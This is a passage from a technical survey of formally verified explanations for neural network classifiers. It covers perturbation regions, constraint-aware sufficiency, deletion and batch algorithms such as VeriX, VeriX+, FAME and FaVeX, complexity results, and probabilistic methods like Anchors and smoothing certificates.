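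Distance limits and unbounded changes can both admit inputs that could never occur, such as a pensioner aged 12. If the model behaves strangely on those, the explanation has to include extra features to guard against them. The remedy is to state which inputs are possible and change the definition of sufficiency to

for every x′ in R that satisfies the constraints and has x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, class(x′) = class(x).

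*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier that grants students interviews based on four courses, L, K, P and A. One student took P and A but not L or K, and got an interview. Without constraints, the only minimal explanation is that the student took P and A and did not take L. But the university requires P before A, so anyone who took A also took P, and "took A, did not take L" is already sufficient.

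This holds in general, because constraints only remove inputs from the region. Every explanation that was sufficient without them remains sufficient, and some can drop features and still be sufficient. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues add in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) that constraints also improve contrastive explanations, because those explanations then rely on changed inputs that could exist.

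Constraints change what an explanation shows about the model. Suppose a different classifier grants an interview to everyone who took P and ignores the other courses. For a student who took P and A, the set {A} is now a minimal explanation, because anyone who took A must also have taken P. The proof is correct, even though the classifier doesn't use A. If P were a protected attribute and A a harmless-looking stand-in, the explanation could hide the dependence on P that an auditor was looking for. An auditor should therefore also ask for the explanation without constraints, or for all minimal explanations, which here include {P}.

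Experts can write some of the rules, such as course prerequisites, but they will probably miss many others. Yu and colleagues instead extract rules automatically from the dataset and report which ones each explanation used, so that a person can check them. Checking matters because a rule with no exceptions in the data may still have exceptions in the world. If no past applicant had debts above twice their income, a program might extract the rule that debts never exceed that limit. The proof would then not cover the first applicant whose debts do, but the explanation "income and debt" would look the same as before.

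### Staying close to the data

Nobody can list the constraints that make a grid of pixels look like a digit, so written rules are little help with images. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study a version of sufficiency that has to hold only for inputs that a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, classifies as resembling the data. In their example, a decision tree separates images of "0" from images of "1". With an ordinary sufficient set, the prediction has to stay the same however the free pixels are filled in, even with parts of a cat, while the detector limits the fillings to those that look like a "0" or a "1".

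They prove that using a detector to choose which inputs count can make explanations much harder to compute. Without a detector, a fast algorithm can decide whether a linear classifier's prediction has a sufficient set of at most k features. With a neural network as the detector, the same problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP. For a generalization of decision trees, the problem goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and the corresponding problem for contrastive sets goes from easy to NP-complete.

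A simple classifier doesn't help, as an extreme case shows. If the classifier gives class 1 to the original input x and class 0 to everything else, then any other input that the detector accepts is an adversarial example. Proving that S is sufficient therefore requires proving that the detector rejects every other input that agrees with x on S. The difficulty of this proof comes entirely from the detector.

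These are worst-case results for yes/no features, and they matter most to people who chose a simple model because it was easy to explain. If the classifier is already a neural network, using another network as the detector leaves the problem in the same complexity class. Amir and colleagues show that the two can be combined into one network. This network could, for instance, compute whether "the detector rejects this input or the class is unchanged", and a verifier can then try to prove that this is always true while the features in S stay fixed. The combined network is larger, so the proof will probably still take longer.

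Whether to trust the detector is a harder question. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that it only approximates the data distribution, and that recognizing unusual inputs can be more difficult than the original classification task. Izza and Marques-Silva object to inferring a distribution at all, because the training data cover a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, and an input that is unlikely under a distribution is still possible. Their objection matters most when someone is trying to fool the model, since an attacker can pick unlikely inputs, and less when the only concern is ordinary variation.

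A strict detector also makes explanations look better than they are. In the extreme, a detector that accepts only the training images leaves so few inputs to check that a handful of pixels may be "sufficient". The error rate that matters is how often the detector rejects genuine new inputs, because the proof doesn't cover them. One way to close this gap is for the deployed system to run the same detector and refuse to classify whatever it rejects. The proof then applies to every input that is in the region, has the listed features at their original values, and gets an answer.

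### Brightness, rotation and other meaningful changes

People often care about changes that have a name, such as a darker photograph or a slightly rotated sign. A uniform change in brightness adds the same number t to every pixel:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + t for every pixel i, with |t| ≤ ε.

All of these images lie inside the l∞ ball of radius ε, so a proof of local robustness over the ball covers them. The ball also contains a vast number of other images, and a model may fail on some of those even if it handles every change in brightness correctly. A region with only the brightness changes is therefore a much fairer test of how the model handles them.

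It doesn't work for explanations made of pixels, however. Holding a single pixel at its original value forces t to be 0, which leaves only the original image. Any one pixel, even in a corner of the background, is then a sufficient set, and the explanation is worthless. (Pixels that are already fully black or white complicate this slightly, because they can't get any darker or lighter.)

The opposite error is to apply an ordinary pixel explanation to a change in brightness. In VeriX's aircraft taxiing example, Wu et al. suggest that explanations at 5% show the model will tolerate changes in brightness due to weather. But weather, like sensor noise, also changes the pixels listed in the explanation, which are assumed to stay fixed. Only an empty explanation at 5%, with no pixels held fixed, would support the claim.

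A better approach is to treat the named changes as the features. If brightness t and rotation angle r generate the image, the classifier becomes a function of these two numbers, and the explanation {r} means that the prediction does not change under any allowed change in brightness as long as the angle is fixed. Brightness is easy to include, since x + t is a weighted sum like those the network already computes. Rotation is harder because pixel values do not change in proportion to the angle. A turn of a few degrees can switch a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white, so a small l∞ ball doesn't contain the rotated image, and a ball large enough to contain it would also contain almost any other image.

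A proof about named changes covers only the changes on the list, so a model proven to handle changes in brightness and rotation may still fail on blur or a raindrop on the lens.

### Fixing the region before seeing the results

Someone who sees the results first can get almost any explanation they want. For the three-feature classifier under l1, a radius of 0.5 supports the claim that the model is robust at this input, and a radius of 2 gives a neat one-feature explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva say only that ε depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover or how much robustness the user needs. Both are questions about the application, and the following procedure answers them before the verifier runs:

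1. Write down what could change the input in practice, and whether the cause is accident or an attacker. Then ask which features could really stay fixed while the others change. If the answer is none, as with sensor noise, prove local robustness instead of computing an explanation.

2. Set the limits from measurements. For a camera, photograph the same scene repeatedly and record how much the pixels differ. For a loan form, compare entries with the corrected records. If no measurements exist, give the reason for the number chosen.

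3. Check a sample of inputs from the region by hand, including some at its edge. They should be possible inputs, and a person should give them the same label as the original. Make sure that the limits are larger than any rounding step.

4. Try the setup on a few inputs that will not appear in the results. If the verifier can't finish, it is legitimate to choose a smaller region at this point, as long as the report gives the original region as well and says why it changed.

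5. Record everything that affects the answer, with a date: the range and unit of each feature, the distance and radius, any constraints and where they came from, the version and threshold of any detector, the order in which the program tries the features, and the time limit.

6. Choose a few other radii in advance, for example half and double the main one, and report the results at all of them. Include the empty explanations, the ones that list every feature, and the timeouts.

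The explanation should state the region in words that its reader can check. For a rejected loan, it could read, "The model rejects every applicant with an income of $38,000 and debts of $21,000 who is 18 to 90 years old, has been in their job for 0 to 50 years, started it after the age of 15, and asks for $5,000 to $20,000." An applicant who asked for $4,000 can then see that the proof does not apply to them.

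## Computing the explanation

Most programs that compute verified explanations of neural networks use some version of the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its original value, which is always sufficient, and tries to free the features one at a time:

1. Choose an order for the features.
2. Free the next feature in the order, together with all those freed so far.
3. Ask the verifier whether the prediction stays the same for every allowed change to the free features.
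4. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the new feature free. Otherwise, fix it again for good.
5. Go back to step 2 until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

In the earlier three-feature classifier, decreasing x₁ by a and increasing x₂ and x₃ by b and c changes the class when 4a + b + c is more than 2. The l∞ radius is again 0.45. If the program tries x₁ first, it frees x₁, because changing x₁ alone can raise the sum to only 1.8. Freeing x₂ as well would allow a sum of 2.25, so the program keeps x₂ fixed. It keeps x₃ fixed for the same reason and reports {x₂, x₃}.

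If the program works in the opposite order, it frees both x₃ and x₂, because together they reach only 0.9. Adding x₁ would bring the sum to 2.7, so the program reports {x₁}. Both explanations are minimal, but one has twice as many features as the other.

### Why a single pass is enough

Sufficiency depends only on the last successful query. The algorithm freed no features after it, so in that query the verifier proved the prediction stable with exactly the final set of free features. If the verifier is sound, the remaining features are therefore sufficient.

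The explanation is minimal because every feature left in it is needed. If feature i stayed fixed, the verifier found an adversarial example when the program tried to free it. That example changes only i and features that were already free. Those features are still free at the end, so the same example shows that i can't be removed from the explanation. The program therefore never has to retry a feature.

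The argument needs a real adversarial example for every fixed feature. An incomplete verifier may stop without finding one, and step 4 then treats the inconclusive result as a "no". Wu proves that VeriX returns a sufficient set if the verifier is sound, and a minimal one if the verifier is also complete. With a time limit, the set is still minimal as long as no query times out.

Checking an explanation is much easier than computing it. An auditor who has the feature set and the adversarial examples can confirm with one verifier query that the set is sufficient. To confirm that the set is minimal, the auditor runs the network once on each example to see that the prediction changes, and checks that the example changes only its own feature and the free ones.

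### Minimal sets and smallest sets

For d features, the deletion algorithm makes d queries, each of which takes exponential time in the worst case. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and each query may involve comparing the predicted digit with nine rivals, so one explanation can require 7,056 proofs. VeriX allows up to 300 seconds per query, so the 784 queries could take as long as 65 hours. The queries also tend to get harder, because each successful proof enlarges the region that the next one has to cover.

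Finding a smallest explanation is even harder. A program can show that a given set of features is insufficient by finding one counterexample, but to find a sufficient set of at most k features, it has to find a set that passes a test over all inputs. Even with an instant, perfect verifier, it would still have to choose which sets to test, and there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 180 pixels out of 784. This search over sets, on top of the test over all inputs, is why the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ and not just NP.

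A program can avoid trying every set by using hitting sets. It keeps a list of the contrastive sets it has found and computes a smallest hitting set of that list. If the verifier proves this hitting set sufficient, it is a smallest explanation. If not, the adversarial example from the verifier provides a new contrastive set for the list, and the program computes a smallest hitting set again.

In each round, the program must solve an NP-hard problem and run a verifier query, and there can be exponentially many rounds. Wu reports that such methods often fail to finish on large models with many features. VeriX therefore computes only a minimal set and tries to keep it small by choosing a good order for checking the features.

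### Which features to try first

The three-feature example suggests trying the least influential features first. Varying them affects the model's output little, so more of them can vary before the prediction might change. To estimate influence, VeriX changes one pixel at a time, either setting it to zero or reversing its brightness, and records how far the model's confidence falls. It then tries the pixels from least to most influential.

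Wu compared this order with a random one, and also compared a complete verifier with an incomplete one that computes bounds but never splits. The digit classifier was tiny, with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each. The radius was again 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs.

| Verifier and order | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, sensitivity order | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 357.0 pixels, 854 s |
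| Complete, random order | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 383.5 pixels, 814 s |
| Incomplete, sensitivity order | 330.8 pixels, 106 s | 385.2 pixels, 858 s |
| Incomplete, random order | 467.4 pixels, 100 s | 400.2 pixels, 816 s |

For digits, the sensitivity order gave explanations that were 39% shorter on average than a random order did, and took only 17 seconds longer. Wu also tried 100 random orders on each of the first ten test images, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a shorter explanation, so the improvement doesn't seem to be the result of a few unlucky random orders.

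The choice of verifier mattered even more. The incomplete verifier saved about 70 seconds per digit but added 150 pixels to the average explanation. It kept the extra pixels because it couldn't prove that they were safe to free, so they reflect the verifier's limits, not how the network classifies digits.

For the traffic signs, the two verifiers gave similar explanations in almost the same time, probably because the radius was very small. At such a radius, simple bounds are usually enough to answer the query, so the complete verifier rarely has to split.

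### Testing many features at once

VeriX tests pixels one by one, even when hundreds in a row can be left out of the explanation. Its successor, VeriX+, tests them in batches, as described in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024). VeriX+ splits the ordered list in half and checks whether the whole first half can be left out. If the verifier proves that it can, one query replaces hundreds. If not, VeriX+ splits that half again, and so on down to single pixels. With a complete verifier, this gives the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one in the same order.

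VeriX+ also changes how pixels are ordered. VeriX measures sensitivity by setting a pixel to zero or reversing it, even when the proof allows a change of only 1%. VeriX+ instead computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if that pixel alone changed within its allowed range. A third change is to compare the predicted class with the most likely alternatives first, since a query can stop as soon as one comparison fails.

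On one of the traffic-sign networks, the original VeriX method took 1,898 seconds and gave explanations averaging 569 pixels. Checking the most likely rivals first cut the time to 1,313 seconds, and adding batches cut it to 394. The new order then reduced the time to 251 seconds and the average explanation to 356 pixels. For a digit network, the time fell from 439 to 42 seconds, but the average explanation shrank by only about five pixels. Wu and colleagues suspect that the original digit explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

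VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm. When the first half of the list can't be freed, QuickXplain tries the second half before splitting either half, so it sometimes avoids the effects of a bad order. With VeriX's order, it shortened the explanations for the same traffic-sign network from 569 to 506 pixels. With the new order, it shortened them by only half a pixel on average and took 79 seconds longer, so it seems to help little once the order is good.

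Batches can also increase the number of queries. If every pixel has to stay fixed, each batch query fails and is wasted. For 784 pixels, QuickXplain needs ten queries if every pixel can be freed but 1,566 if none can, about twice as many as one-by-one deletion. Batches therefore work best when the explanation is short.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Another way to save time is to make each query easier. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike to get a smaller network. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the predicted class's range lies entirely above every other range, the original network must make the same prediction. A set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

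The converse doesn't hold, because merging alone can make the ranges overlap. When they overlap, the program runs the original network on an adversarial example for the small network. If the original prediction changes too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified three-feature network. With features 2 and 3 fixed, merging three hidden neurons into one gives a range of 31 to 59 for the predicted class and 12 to 28 for its rival. These ranges don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which do overlap. Merging only two of the neurons instead narrows them to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, so feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

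Given enough time, the method returns the same explanation as ordinary deletion. It cut the average time by 41% for digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs) and 56% for traffic signs, but explaining a traffic sign still took almost three hours.

The savings matter more when total time is limited. A program that stops early leaves every untested feature fixed, so its explanation is sufficient but too long. With 100 seconds per digit, ordinary deletion stopped at an average of 409 pixels and the merging method reached 204, so about half of the longer explanation was there only because time ran out.

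### Adding up worst cases

All of these methods need an order for the features, but choosing a good one requires some idea of which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this circularity in *FAME* by choosing whole batches of features without a fixed order.

Testing each feature separately and freeing all those that pass can give a wrong explanation. The earlier classifier, for example, gives class 1 when x₁ + x₂ is more than 1. At the input (1, 1) with radius 0.5, either feature can vary alone without changing the class, but lowering both to 0.5 changes it.

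FAME deals with this by adding up the features' effects. For each rival class i, it computes a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. A set A of features can go free if

bᵢ + (the sum of cᵢⱼ over all j in A) ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

Here bᵢ is the bound at the original input, and cᵢⱼ is the most that changing feature j can add to it. If the sum is exactly 0, the two classes might tie, so a strict inequality is safer. In the two-feature example, b is −1 and each c is 0.5. Freeing one feature brings the sum to −0.5, which is safe, while freeing both brings it to 0, where the class changes.

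FAME is designed to free as many features as possible without breaking any of these limits. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which each freed feature uses up part of the limits. Solving it exactly is NP-hard with more than two classes, so FAME uses a greedy rule that repeatedly frees the feature that uses the smallest share of the tightest limit. On one of the digit networks, a single round of the greedy rule left 448 pixels in the explanation and took 0.35 seconds, while an exact solver left 441 and took 4.4 seconds.

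A linear bound that must hold while all 784 pixels change is usually very loose. FAME therefore computes bounds for inputs in which at most m pixels change, then frees at most m pixels. It tries different values of m, keeps the largest batch it can free, and repeats the process with those pixels free. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels with the same kind of bounds. The resulting explanation is sufficient but may not be minimal, because the bounds can fail to show that a pixel is safe to free. A final pass with VeriX+ and an exact verifier can remove such pixels from the explanation.

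| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

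FAME alone was faster on all four networks, often much faster. Its explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network were longer than those from VeriX+, although Boumazouza and colleagues claim consistently smaller explanations. A single greedy round on that network gave an explanation size of 243 pixels, so the later rounds, which should shorten explanations, seem to have made them longer.

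The final VeriX+ pass made little difference to the size of the explanations. For the convolutional sign network, it took over two minutes and removed nothing. Running it was still somewhat useful, because nobody could know beforehand that there was nothing to remove.

### Models that are already sums

In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the model adds up the networks' outputs. The effects of different features therefore add up exactly, so the method doesn't need a loose bound. With two classes, finding a smallest explanation then takes little computation.

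Suppose a model rejects a loan whenever a total score is above 0, and one application scores 1.0. For each feature, find how far its own contribution could fall within the perturbation region:

| Feature | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|
| Years in job | 0.2 |
| Age | 0.3 |
| Debt | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.9 |

We can free the features in this order as long as their total fall stays below 1.0. The falls for years in job and age add up to 0.5, and adding debt would bring the total to 1.2, so the explanation is debt and income. No explanation can be shorter, because the falls for any three features add up to at least 1.2. The deletion algorithm might happen to free income first and end up with debt, age and years in job, which is a minimal explanation but a longer one.

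The verifier only has to find the lowest output of each small network over a range of one input. It can do this for all the features in parallel, and the remaining steps are sorting and addition. If the program uses bounds instead of exact values, the explanation is still sufficient as long as the bounds never underestimate how far an output can fall, but it may not be the smallest. The method requires each feature to have its own limits, so it doesn't suit an l1 limit, which all the features share.

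With three or more classes, each feature has a separate worst case for each rival class, so the program is again FAME's knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

Feature interactions make the smallest explanation harder to find, even with two classes. Suppose a score starts at 0.5 and the model subtracts ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) for each pair of features on some list. At the original input all features are 0, and each may rise to 1. If both features in a pair are free, they can rise to 1 and lower the score to −0.5. If either stays at 0, that pair subtracts nothing. An explanation must therefore contain at least one feature from every pair on the list. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

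Interactions can make a single sufficiency check hard too. If the model subtracts |xᵢ − xⱼ| for each pair instead, finding the lowest possible score means setting each feature to 0 or 1 so that as many pairs as possible differ. This is the maximum cut problem, which is also NP-hard. A program could add up the worst case of each pair separately and still get a sufficient set, but the set may be larger than necessary because this method lets a feature take different values in different pairs, which is impossible for a real input.

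Leaving out interactions also limits what a model can learn. A purely additive model can't learn that debt matters more when income is low, unless someone gives it a combined feature such as the ratio of debt to income.

### How timeouts end up in an explanation

For ordinary networks, the main obstacle is still queries that the verifier can't settle in time. De Palma and Urban's system, FaVeX, is designed to reduce the number of these queries and to report them more accurately.

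FaVeX starts by testing features in batches, as VeriX+ does, but gives each batch query a tenth of the normal time limit. Once a single feature has failed, it tests the rest one by one, because later batches rarely succeed. Consecutive queries usually differ by one free feature, so FaVeX can start from the previous query's ReLU splits. When it looks for an adversarial example, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the prediction last time and varies only the new feature.

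De Palma and Urban ran all the algorithms with the same verifier, so differences in time come from the algorithms. On traffic signs, with a network of 100 ReLUs, one-by-one deletion took 688 seconds, binary search took 477 and FaVeX took 30. Most of the gain came from the narrower search for adversarial examples. On much larger networks the improvement was smaller, and reusing the splits hardly helped. One-by-one deletion was faster than binary search on most of these networks, because the explanations were long, which made many batch queries fail.

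A small network trained on breast cancer data with nine features shows how timeouts affect an explanation. The radius is 0.6, and the program tries the features in order from 1 to 9. The standard method frees features 1 to 5, then finds an adversarial example for feature 6, so that feature stays fixed. The check on feature 7 times out, so it stays fixed too. The method then frees feature 8, but the check on feature 9 times out and that feature also stays fixed. The explanation is features 6, 7 and 9, but only feature 6 has been shown to be needed.

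FaVeX can instead compute what De Palma and Urban call a verifier-optimal explanation. It lists feature 7 as "unknown" and leaves it free in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes adversarial examples easier to find. The verifier now finds one for feature 8 and one for feature 9. The final explanation lists features 6, 8 and 9, each with an example that changes the prediction, and feature 7 as unknown.

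Separating the two groups is useful, but the labels are easy to misread. De Palma and Urban describe features 6, 8 and 9 as more important than feature 7, which their own example doesn't support. The standard run proved that changing features 1 to 5 and 8 can't alter the prediction while the others stay fixed, so the adversarial example for feature 8 must change feature 7 too. Feature 8 could be left out of the explanation, since features 6, 7 and 9 are sufficient. Listing it therefore conflicts with the formal definition of a verifier-optimal explanation, which requires that the verifier can't free any listed feature on top of those already free.

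If a standard explanation has p features with adversarial examples and t features whose checks timed out, any minimal explanation inside it contains all p of the first kind and at most p + t features in total. In the breast cancer example, that means between one and three features. This calculation doesn't work for the verifier-optimal method. In that method's result, feature 8 has an adversarial example but can still be removed.

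### The largest networks so far

The size of network that can be explained depends on whether the explanation has to be minimal. According to De Palma and Urban, earlier work computed minimal explanations for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their own tests on networks with 100 ReLUs probably produced explanations that are close to minimal. For traffic signs, methods that should give identical explanations produced ones averaging 286.99 and 287.02 pixels, which suggests that only a few queries timed out.

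Researchers have computed sufficient, though not necessarily minimal, explanations for much larger networks. VeriX used an incomplete verifier to explain predictions of a traffic-sign classifier with 106,416 ReLUs, taking about two and a half hours per image at a radius of 3%. FAME also reports explanations for a small residual network, a deeper type of architecture, on CIFAR-10.

The largest network with published results appears to be one that FaVeX explained, with seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds, and the results are averages over only three images per dataset:

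| Images and method | Pixels in explanation | With an adversarial example | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| Digits, verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| CIFAR-10, verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

In the standard explanations, the verifier found no adversarial example for any pixel. By the calculation above, the minimal explanation inside the 452 pixels could have anywhere from 0 to 452 pixels. Seven hours of computing on a photograph proved that 731 of its 1,024 pixels are enough to determine the prediction, but didn't show whether any of them is needed. The verifier-optimal runs did find adversarial examples, which prove that the network isn't locally robust around these images.

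The developers of these networks trained them specifically for verified robustness, so ordinary networks of the same size would probably be harder cases. Large language models, with billions of parameters, are far larger than any network in these experiments.

### What to look for in a report

A list of features and the word "verified" are not enough to judge an explanation. A report should also include:

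- The radius, with its distance measure.

- The feature order and how the program chose it. For the 100-ReLU traffic-sign network, VeriX's order gave an average of 852 pixels and FaVeX's gave 287, with the same images, radius and verifier. No order is best everywhere, though. For digits, the VeriX+ order gave slightly shorter explanations than either of FaVeX's.

- The time limit, and whether it applies to each query or to the whole explanation. A limit on the whole explanation can leave features in it that the program never tested.

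- The share of listed features that timed out, and whether those features stayed fixed or free in later queries. If the share is zero, the explanation is minimal. If it is 100%, the length mostly reflects how good the verifier is.

Averages also need a note on how empty explanations were counted. VeriX+ and FAME both leave out images where the model is locally robust, for which the explanation is empty, so their averages describe only the remaining images. Comparing averages from different papers is also risky. At the same radius of 5%, VeriX+ averaged about 180 pixels for a fully connected digit network in its developers' tests and 280 in FAME's.

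## Weaker guarantees when a full proof costs too much

When a full proof takes too long, people often settle for a guarantee that covers most of the allowed changes, or for one about importance scores instead of the prediction.

### Keeping the prediction most of the time

The most direct way to weaken sufficiency is to let a few changes break the prediction. Choose a probability p, such as 0.95, and a distribution from which to draw changed inputs. S is a probabilistic sufficient set if

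P(class(x′) = class(x), given x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S) ≥ p.

In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) study this definition for yes/no features, where each free feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At p = 1, the definition becomes ordinary sufficiency with no distance limit. They argue that p = 1 is too strict for images because altering one small region can often change a classifier's answer. An ordinary sufficient set therefore has to cover much of the image, however small the object is.

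One of their example functions outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 0. The input (1, 1, 1) gives 1, and fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees that output. Fixing only x₁ keeps the output at 1 for three of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃, so {x₁} is good enough at p = 0.7.

The same function shows that adding a feature can make a set worse, which never happens with ordinary sufficient sets. With nothing fixed, the output is 1 for five of the eight inputs, or 62.5%. Fixing x₃ at 1 lowers this to 25%, because the output is then 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1.

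This breaks the deletion algorithm's guarantee of a minimal set. Suppose p = 0.7 and the program tries to free the features in order. It can't free x₁, because {x₂, x₃} preserves the output only half the time, and it can't free x₂ for the same reason. It then frees x₃ and reports {x₁, x₂}, although {x₁} alone is enough.

A weaker guarantee isn't necessarily easier to compute. One counterexample is enough to refute ordinary sufficiency, but deciding whether at least 95% of inputs keep the prediction effectively requires counting them. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for any p strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether fixing some set of at most k features keeps the prediction with probability at least p is complete for the class NPᴾᴾ. The NP part comes from choosing the set and the PP part from comparing its probability with p. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network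 Decisions* (2019) describes NPᴾᴾ as presumably much harder than either NP or PP. The problem is somewhat easier for simple models. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that it is in NP for decision trees.

The counting is hard only when the true probability may be extremely close to p. Few users care whether a set scores 94.9999% or 95%, and a program can check a set by sampling if they ignore such cases. Choosing a small set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. The useless answer of listing all d features is always within a factor of d, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better factor in the worst case.

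### Anchors and its two probabilities

Anchors, the sampling-based method that VeriX and others use for comparison, searches for probabilistic sufficient sets but does not guarantee the smallest. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes an explanation as a rule. For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that any text containing "not" and "bad" is classified as "positive". For tabular data, a rule can use ranges, such as predicting a bad loan whenever the applicant's credit score is at most 649.

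The program starts with an empty rule and considers each condition it could add. It draws changed inputs that satisfy each candidate rule, uses most of its samples on the candidates that look best, and keeps the best one. It repeats this until the samples show with high confidence that the rule's precision, the share of changed inputs satisfying the rule for which the prediction stays the same, is at least 95%.

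The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities. The precision describes the model, and the confidence level describes the risk that an unrepresentative sample made the precision look higher than it is. More samples can raise the confidence level, but they can't make a rule with 95% precision more reliable.

Both depend on how the program draws the changed inputs, and this choice matters as much as the choice of a perturbation region. For text, Anchors replaces free words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones. For images, it pastes another image over the free segments, which Ribeiro and colleagues admit is "quite unrealistic".

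Wu tested Anchors with a similar change, taking 100 explanations of handwritten digits and 100 of traffic signs and replacing the area outside each explanation with parts of other images from the same dataset. An explanation passed only if the prediction stayed the same under every replacement. The last column below gives the calculated number out of 100 that would pass if each explanation had a precision of exactly 95% and the replacements were independent.

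| Replacements per image | Digits that passed | Signs that passed | Expected at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 72 | 60 |
| 100 | 52 | 23 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 40 | 16 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 15 | almost 0 |

After 1,000 replacements, only 37 digit explanations and 15 sign explanations still held. This is a good reason not to treat an anchor as a proof, but it doesn't show that Anchors failed to meet its guarantee. A rule that fails one time in 20 will almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, and more explanations held than that failure rate would predict.

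Wu lists VeriX's explanations as 100% robust next to these figures, but the proofs cover only small changes in brightness, not replaced backgrounds. The comparison doesn't test VeriX's explanations on replaced backgrounds, where they might do badly because they fix only 181 pixels of a digit on average, while Anchors fixes 495. A fair test would apply the same changes to both. Anchors was much faster, taking 13 seconds per digit while VeriX took 175.

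### How close a failure can be

High precision does not guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example. Suppose one feature is free, its original value is 0.5, and the program samples it uniformly between 0 and 1. If the prediction changes only between 0.501 and 0.541, then 96% of samples keep the original prediction, but raising the feature by just over 0.001 changes it. Moving that interval closer to 0.5 would shrink this distance without changing the 96%.

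With many features, the failure doesn't even have to be in an odd little gap. Take a digit with 600 free pixels, each of which may change by up to ε in either direction, and suppose the class changes when the sum of all the changes exceeds some threshold. If the program samples each change evenly and independently, most of them cancel out. The sum has a standard deviation of

ε × √(600/3) ≈ 14.1ε,

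so a threshold of about 23.3ε leaves 95% of samples with the original class. An adversary doesn't have to let the changes cancel. Raising every pixel by slightly more than 23.3ε/600, about 4% of the allowed radius, crosses the threshold. Even if only one random sample in a million changed the class, the adversary would need only about 11% of the radius.

Sampling is still attractive because it takes little computation. If more than a share q of the changes broke the prediction, the chance that n randomly sampled changes would all leave it intact would be less than (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 5%, 59 samples bring this chance below 5%. Jin, Xue and colleagues use this calculation in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) and point out that the required number of samples depends only on the error rate and the confidence level, so it is the same for a network with 20 ReLUs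 as for one with billions. Showing that fewer than one change in a million breaks the prediction takes about three million samples at the same confidence level, which may still be feasible when a proof isn't.

### Smoothing the model to get a certificate

People who use importance scores often keep only the highest-scoring features. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show that a prediction based on those features can be fragile. In their example, a network labels a photograph "goldfish", and still does when given only the top quarter of the features by SHAP score. Revealing one more patch of the photograph changes the label to "axolotl".

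They call an explanation stable if revealing any combination of the hidden features leaves the predicted class unchanged. "Stable" here describes the class, not the importance scores, which could change completely. In the language of verified explanations, a stable explanation is a sufficient set for a region in which each free feature can take only its original value or zero. The region therefore excludes slightly darker patches and patches from other photographs.

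Checking all the combinations is usually impossible, so Xue and colleagues change the model. Their smoothed model makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability λ and sets it to zero otherwise, and averages the original model's class probabilities over the copies. Revealing or hiding one feature can affect only the copies that would have kept it, a share λ of the total. It can therefore move each average by at most λ, and the gap between the top two classes by at most 2λ. The class stays the same for up to

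r = (top average − second average) / 2λ

revealed features, rounded down. (If r is a whole number, the two classes could tie.) With λ = 1/4 and averages of 0.85 and 0.05, r is 1.6, so the certificate covers any one additional feature. The same formula, using the averages for the complete input, bounds how many features outside the explanation can be hidden.

This is a proof only if the averages are exact. Choosing independently whether to keep each feature would require up to 2ⁿ copies for n features. Xue and colleagues instead coordinate these choices so that they need only 64 different copies, and their proof still holds because it doesn't assume independence.

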